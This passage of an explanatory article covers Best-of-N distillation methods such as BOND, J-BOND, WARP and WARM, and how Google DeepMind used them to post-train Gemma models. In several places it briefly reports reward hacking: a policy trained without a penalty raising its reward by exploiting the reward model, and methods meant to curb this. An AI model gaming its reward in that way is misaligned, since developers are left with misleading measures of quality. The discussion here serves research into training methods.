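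They first trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, using each method at several strengths. Of the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL divergence, half came from vBoN, 33% from PPO, 10% from DPO and 7% from BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues. When they instead measured success by how often a response beat one from the reference policy, vBoN again had half, but DPO had 42% and PPO 4%.

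Best-of-N sampling itself still did better than every trained model. The chart may understate its lead, because the team plotted it using the formula log N − (N−1)/N for its KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. For the three answers in the example at N = 4, the formula gives 0.64, while the true value is 0.56.

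In a second test, Amini and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with N set to 100. They scored the summaries with a larger reward model not used in training, which makes this a better check on reward hacking than BOND's curves. vBoN clearly beat PPO at low sampling temperature (little randomness) and roughly matched it at high temperature.

Sessa and colleagues object that drawing so many responses per prompt is impractical with millions of prompts. At 200 responses per prompt, a million prompts would require 200 million responses before training begins. In the ICLR version, they compared J-BOND on Gemma 7B with their own variant of vBoN, at five values of N from 4 to 512, and J-BOND had the better trade-off. But their variant replaced vBoN's careful quantile estimates with J-BOND's crude reward from two anchor responses, so the result is only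 weak evidence about vBoN as originally designed.

BoNBoN learns from the worst of the N responses as well as the best. One part of its loss trains the model to imitate the best response, as in BOND's forward divergence. The other part compares the best response with the worst and resembles DPO, except that the theory of Best-of-N sampling determines how far apart the two responses' probabilities should move. Gui and colleagues report that the trained model often beats the original while changing little else about its responses. In the summarisation test of Amini and colleagues, BoNBoN performed comparably to the other methods only at low temperatures.

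### Where repeated distillation leads

Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Faster WIND* that, as rounds of Best-of-N continue indefinitely, the policy approaches a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. Each policy's payoff is the average, over its own responses, of the logarithm of the probability that the other policy's response scores no higher. Repeated Best-of-N thus has much in common with self-play, in which a model trains to beat its own current version.

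Without a constraint, the policy ends up giving only the highest-scoring responses. In the example, the good answer already has a probability of 99.9% after five rounds of Best-of-2. Yang and colleagues also proved that mixing in some of the original reference policy at every round leads to an equilibrium with a KL penalty. This would address J-BOND's tendency to drift.

The logarithm makes this game hard to solve, so they replaced it with one in which the payoff is the probability of winning. When the penalty is small, the two games have almost the same solution. Their algorithm for the simpler game, WIND, performed as well as J-BOND or better across several benchmarks, with less sampling and less training compute. They call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive", which is a fair objection to versions that draw many responses per prompt but applies less to J-BOND, which draws three.

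Distillation is also useful when a model can't use Best-of-N sampling while responding. A voice assistant, for example, has to start speaking before it has finished composing its answer, so it can't compare several complete answers first. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a way around this. The method takes a model's lowest-scoring turns from real dialogues, has the same model generate alternatives, and pairs the best candidate with the worst. It has the same aim as BOND but uses a different algorithm, DPO, to train on these pairs.

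Other researchers keep Best-of-N sampling when the model is in use and train the model to produce good results with it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this with distillation, where a single round can make the policy only as good as Best-of-N sampling from the starting model. A model trained for Best-of-N learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, since drawing N responses is of little use if they are all alike. Unlike a distilled model, it must still generate N responses for each answer.

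## Post-training the Gemma models

Google DeepMind publishes the weights of its Gemma models but discloses much less about how it trains them. For six of the releases, the teams have published the following about the reinforcement learning stage and Sessa's role:

| Release | Reinforcement learning method | Sessa's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (early 2024) | A "novel" algorithm, not named | Core contributor, one of 12 |
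| Gemma 1.1 (spring 2024) | J-BOND | Same report as Gemma 1 |
| RecurrentGemma (2024) | J-BOND | Author |
| CodeGemma 7B 1.1 (May 2024) | J-BOND | One of seven people thanked for reinforcement learning |
| Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Improved versions of BOND and of two weight-averaging methods | Contributor |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Not named, but the overall approach is "similar" to Gemma 3's | Core contributor, one of 76 |

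### The first releases

The Gemma Team wrote in *Gemma* only that it had used "a novel reinforcement learning algorithm" after supervised fine-tuning. A few months later, Sessa and colleagues disclosed that they had used J-BOND, their practical version of Best-of-N distillation, to produce Gemma 1.1, an update to the first models. They had also used it for RecurrentGemma, which departs from the usual transformer design to run more efficiently, and for an updated version of CodeGemma, a programming model.

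The original Gemma 1 probably used a different algorithm from J-BOND. *CodeGemma* (CodeGemma Team, 2024) covers a first version from April 2024 and a second from May. It reports that the second version of the 7B chat model uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the first, based on the one in Gemma 1.1. If the first version followed Gemma 1, then J-BOND was new in Gemma 1.1.

The second version of CodeGemma solved 60.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a Python programming test, up from 56.1%, and its score in school mathematics rose from 41.2% to 47.3%. The team had also changed how it generated synthetic training data, so J-BOND may not account for all of the improvement.

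For Gemma 1.1 itself, Sessa and colleagues cite a comparison with a chat model from Mistral. Human raters compared the models' answers to about 1,000 prompts testing instruction following and about 400 testing basic safety. Counting a tie as half a win, the larger Gemma won 61.2% of the instruction comparisons and 63.5% of the safety ones. The smaller Gemma, with 2 billion parameters against Mistral's 7 billion, won 45% and 60.1%. Gemma 1.1 was competitive, but we can't tell from these results how much J-BOND contributed, because the Mistral model also had different pre-training.

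The acknowledgement in *CodeGemma* is the most specific of Sessa's credits because it names his work as reinforcement learning. All seven people thanked for that work also co-authored both BOND and a second method, WARP.

### WARP: averaging trained models

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If two models start from the same weights and train separately, averaging their weights number by number usually gives a model that works, often better than either of the two. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), short for "weight averaged rewarded policies", uses this to get more reward from RLHF for a given distance from the reference policy. Sessa is one of the paper's ten authors. The method averages weights at three points.

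Like J-BOND, WARP penalizes the policy's KL divergence from an anchor that follows the policy. The anchor usually moves 1% of the way towards the policy at each training step, so the starting model makes up 37% of it after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The penalty therefore keeps the policy close to the starting model early in training and gradually allows it to move further away.

The team tested this on Gemma 7B. With a fixed anchor and a penalty strength of 0.1, the reward soon levelled off at about −0.62. Reducing the strength to 0.01 raised that level to about −0.46. With no penalty, the reward rose sharply, but mostly through reward hacking, and the policy moved so far that the team stopped the run after about 1,000 of the planned 9,000 steps. The moving anchor gave a better trade-off than any of these, although the fixed anchor with a strength of 0.01 matched it while the policy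 was still close to the reference.

**Merging separate policies.** The team trains two or more policies from the same starting weights, each with its own anchor. The only difference between the runs is the order of the prompts. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that two runs made to the starting weights, and Ω the angle between these changes. The merged model is

start + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] × δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] × δ₂

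where λ sets the balance between the two and is normally 0.5. The team applies the formula separately to each of the model's 28 layers.

Ramé and colleagues found that the changes are almost at right angles to each other. At that angle, the formula multiplies each change by 0.71, so if both changes have length 1, the merged change also has length 1. A plain average would multiply each by 0.5 and give a merged change of length 0.71, leaving the model closer to its starting point. In the experiments, the merged model earned more reward than either of the two policies or their plain average, though its KL divergence was slightly higher than the plain average's.

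**Going part of the way back.** The last step mixes the merged model with the starting one:

new model = (1 − η) × start + η × merged model

The team usually sets η to 0.3, which keeps 70% of the starting weights. This reduces the reward, but it reduces the KL divergence proportionally more. The team tried different values of η and found models with a better trade-off than any point along the original training runs.

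This step also counters the drift that a moving anchor allows in J-BOND: WARP lets the policies drift and then brings them back.

The new model can serve as the starting point for another round. The team ran five rounds and compared the results side by side with three Mistral models, on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5:

| Model (all Gemma 7B) | Mistral 7B v1 | Mistral 7B v2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
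| Gemma 1.0 | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| REINFORCE with a moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Models trained with WARP outperformed both released versions of Gemma, but they stopped improving after the third round. The third-round model scored 66.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 55.6% for Gemma 1.1, and 31.0% on a test of competition mathematics, compared with 25.6%. It scored 6.4 points higher than Gemma 1.1 on one programming test and 3.1 points higher on another, but only 1.2 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

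In the table, REINFORCE with a moving anchor did as well as Gemma 1.1, which was trained with J-BOND. In the BOND team's own comparison, J-BOND scored only slightly higher than REINFORCE with a fixed anchor. Much of that small lead may therefore come from J-BOND's moving anchor rather than from imitating Best-of-N sampling. This is only a hint, because the runs may have used different data and reward models.

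Training with WARP for three rounds, with two policies in each, takes 46,000 steps, about five times as many as a single run of 9,000. Ramé and colleagues call the extra training "a feature rather than a bug", because it offers a way to turn more computing power into a better model, and the finished model is no slower to use. They also acknowledge that their reward model is accurate only near the reference policy. It was the largest one available, so they had no stronger model to check it against and had to rely on the side-by-side comparisons and standard tests.

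### The Gemma 3 recipe

Gemma 3 brought these methods together. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025), post-training had two parts.

One was distillation from a teacher, a larger model that already follows instructions. The small model learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. It learns more this way than from a finished answer, because the probabilities also show which other words were plausible. The team cites a method in which the small model trains on responses it wrote itself, and so learns from its own mistakes. BOND is distillation in a different sense, because it involves no larger teacher.

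The other part was reinforcement learning, based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARP and WARM. The team does not explain the improvements or how it combined the three methods. In their original forms, BOND trains a policy, WARP merges several trained policies, and WARM improves the reward model.

In *WARM*, which Sessa did not co-author, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models and averaged their weights to reduce reward hacking. They trace reward hacking to two problems. The policy changes during training and produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from, and the human preferences used to train the reward model are inconsistent.

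Gemma 3's training also used rewards that don't depend on a model of human preferences. For mathematics problems, the policy earned a reward for reaching the known correct answer, and for programming it got feedback from running the code. These rewards are harder to hack because an appealing explanation doesn't earn any reward for a wrong answer.

The Gemma 3 team tested its models both before and after post-training, which gives a rough idea of where the improvement over Gemma 2 came from. These are the scores of the two 27B models, in per cent:

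| Test | Gemma 2, before | Gemma 3, before | Gemma 2, after | Gemma 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 42.1 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 74.6 | 82.6 | 91.1 | 95.9 |
| HumanEval, programming | 51.2 | 48.8 | 51.8 | 87.8 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 75.2 | 78.6 | 76.2 | 76.9 |

Before post-training, Gemma 3 led Gemma 2 by eight points in competition mathematics and was slightly behind in programming. Afterwards it led by 33 points in mathematics and 36 in programming. The effect is even clearer in the 4B model, whose score in competition mathematics rose from 24.2% to 75.6% with post-training, well above that of the much larger Gemma 2. General knowledge hardly changed, as one would expect if post-training mostly improves how a model applies knowledge it already has.

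The new post-training therefore seems to have greatly improved the model's mathematics and programming. How much BOND or WARP contributed is unknown, because the team published experiments on the model's architecture and its handling of images, but none that removed individual parts of the post-training. Mathematics and programming are also the subjects with checkable rewards, so much of the gain may come from those rewards or from the larger teacher.

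Sessa was listed as a core contributor on Gemma 1 but only as a contributor on Gemma 3, although the Gemma 3 recipe included his own method. The reports don't define these categories, and this case suggests they are a poor guide to whose ideas went into a model.

### Gemma 4

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes the model's post-training as "similar" to that of Gemma 3. The main difference is a thinking mode, in which the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. The team doesn't name any algorithms this time, though BOND and WARP may well still be in use.

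On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which, Gemma 4 31B scored 1451 on 19 June 2026 and Gemma 3 27B scored 1366. Under the usual Elo formula, this 85-point gap means people would prefer the newer model's answer about 62% of the time. The gap is much larger than the scores' margins of error, which are 8 and 4 points. The highest-scoring model that day, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 1508 and would win about 58% of comparisons with Gemma 4.

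Scores from different dates are not comparable. Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary score of 1338 in March 2025 and scored 28 points higher in June 2026, although the model had not changed. Comparing Gemma 4's score with the March 2025 figure would overstate the improvement by a third.

Post-training alone also can't account for the 85 points. Gemma 4 31B is a somewhat larger model, with new pre-training and a changed architecture. Some of its biggest gains don't depend on the thinking mode. On a test of finding and using information in texts of 128,000 tokens, it scored 96.4% without thinking, against 66.0% for Gemma 3. Changes in architecture or pre-training could easily explain that gain. In other tests, thinking probably made a large difference. On AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, Gemma 4 scored 89.2% with thinking, while Gemma 3, which has no such mode, scored 20.8%. The team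 did not publish a test that changed only the post-training.

Crediting the gain to one person is even less justified, because the report lists 76 core contributors and more than 200 others without describing what each did.

### Statements on alignment and safety

Sessa describes his field as reinforcement learning and the "alignment of language models to human feedback". Alignment in this sense is a narrower goal than ensuring a highly capable system does what people intend even when they can't check its work.

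His other known statements on the subject are in papers with many authors. Sessa and his 19 co-authors end the BOND paper with the hope that it will help make AI systems "safer and more reliable". In *WARP*, Ramé and colleagues express a similar hope but are more explicit about their method's limits, writing that it improves only policy optimisation, leaves other problems of RLHF unsolved, and should be one part of a broader approach to safety.

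Both papers also draw a connection to iterated amplification, an idea from AI safety research that Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested in 2018. It is meant for tasks too difficult for a person to judge directly. A person and several copies of a model work together to do better than the model alone, and the model then learns to imitate the group. The cycle can repeat with the improved model.

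BOND has the same cycle as amplification, with the best of several attempts in place of the group's work. But the reward model that picks the best attempt doesn't improve along with the policy, so BOND doesn't address the problem of judging work that exceeds the judge's own ability, which amplification was designed for. Ramé and colleagues compare WARP's merging of policies to collaboration between agents. They add that if AI develops this way, developers would need to repeat safety assessments as models improve, to catch risks early.

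The Gemma reports discuss safety at greater length. In *Gemma*, for example, the team acknowledges that it can't stop people from retraining the models for harmful purposes and that releasing the weights is irreversible. It still concludes that Gemma would have a negligible effect on the overall risk from AI, because more capable systems were already available. These are the positions of Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, and Sessa's listing as a contributor doesn't show whether he wrote them or agrees with them.
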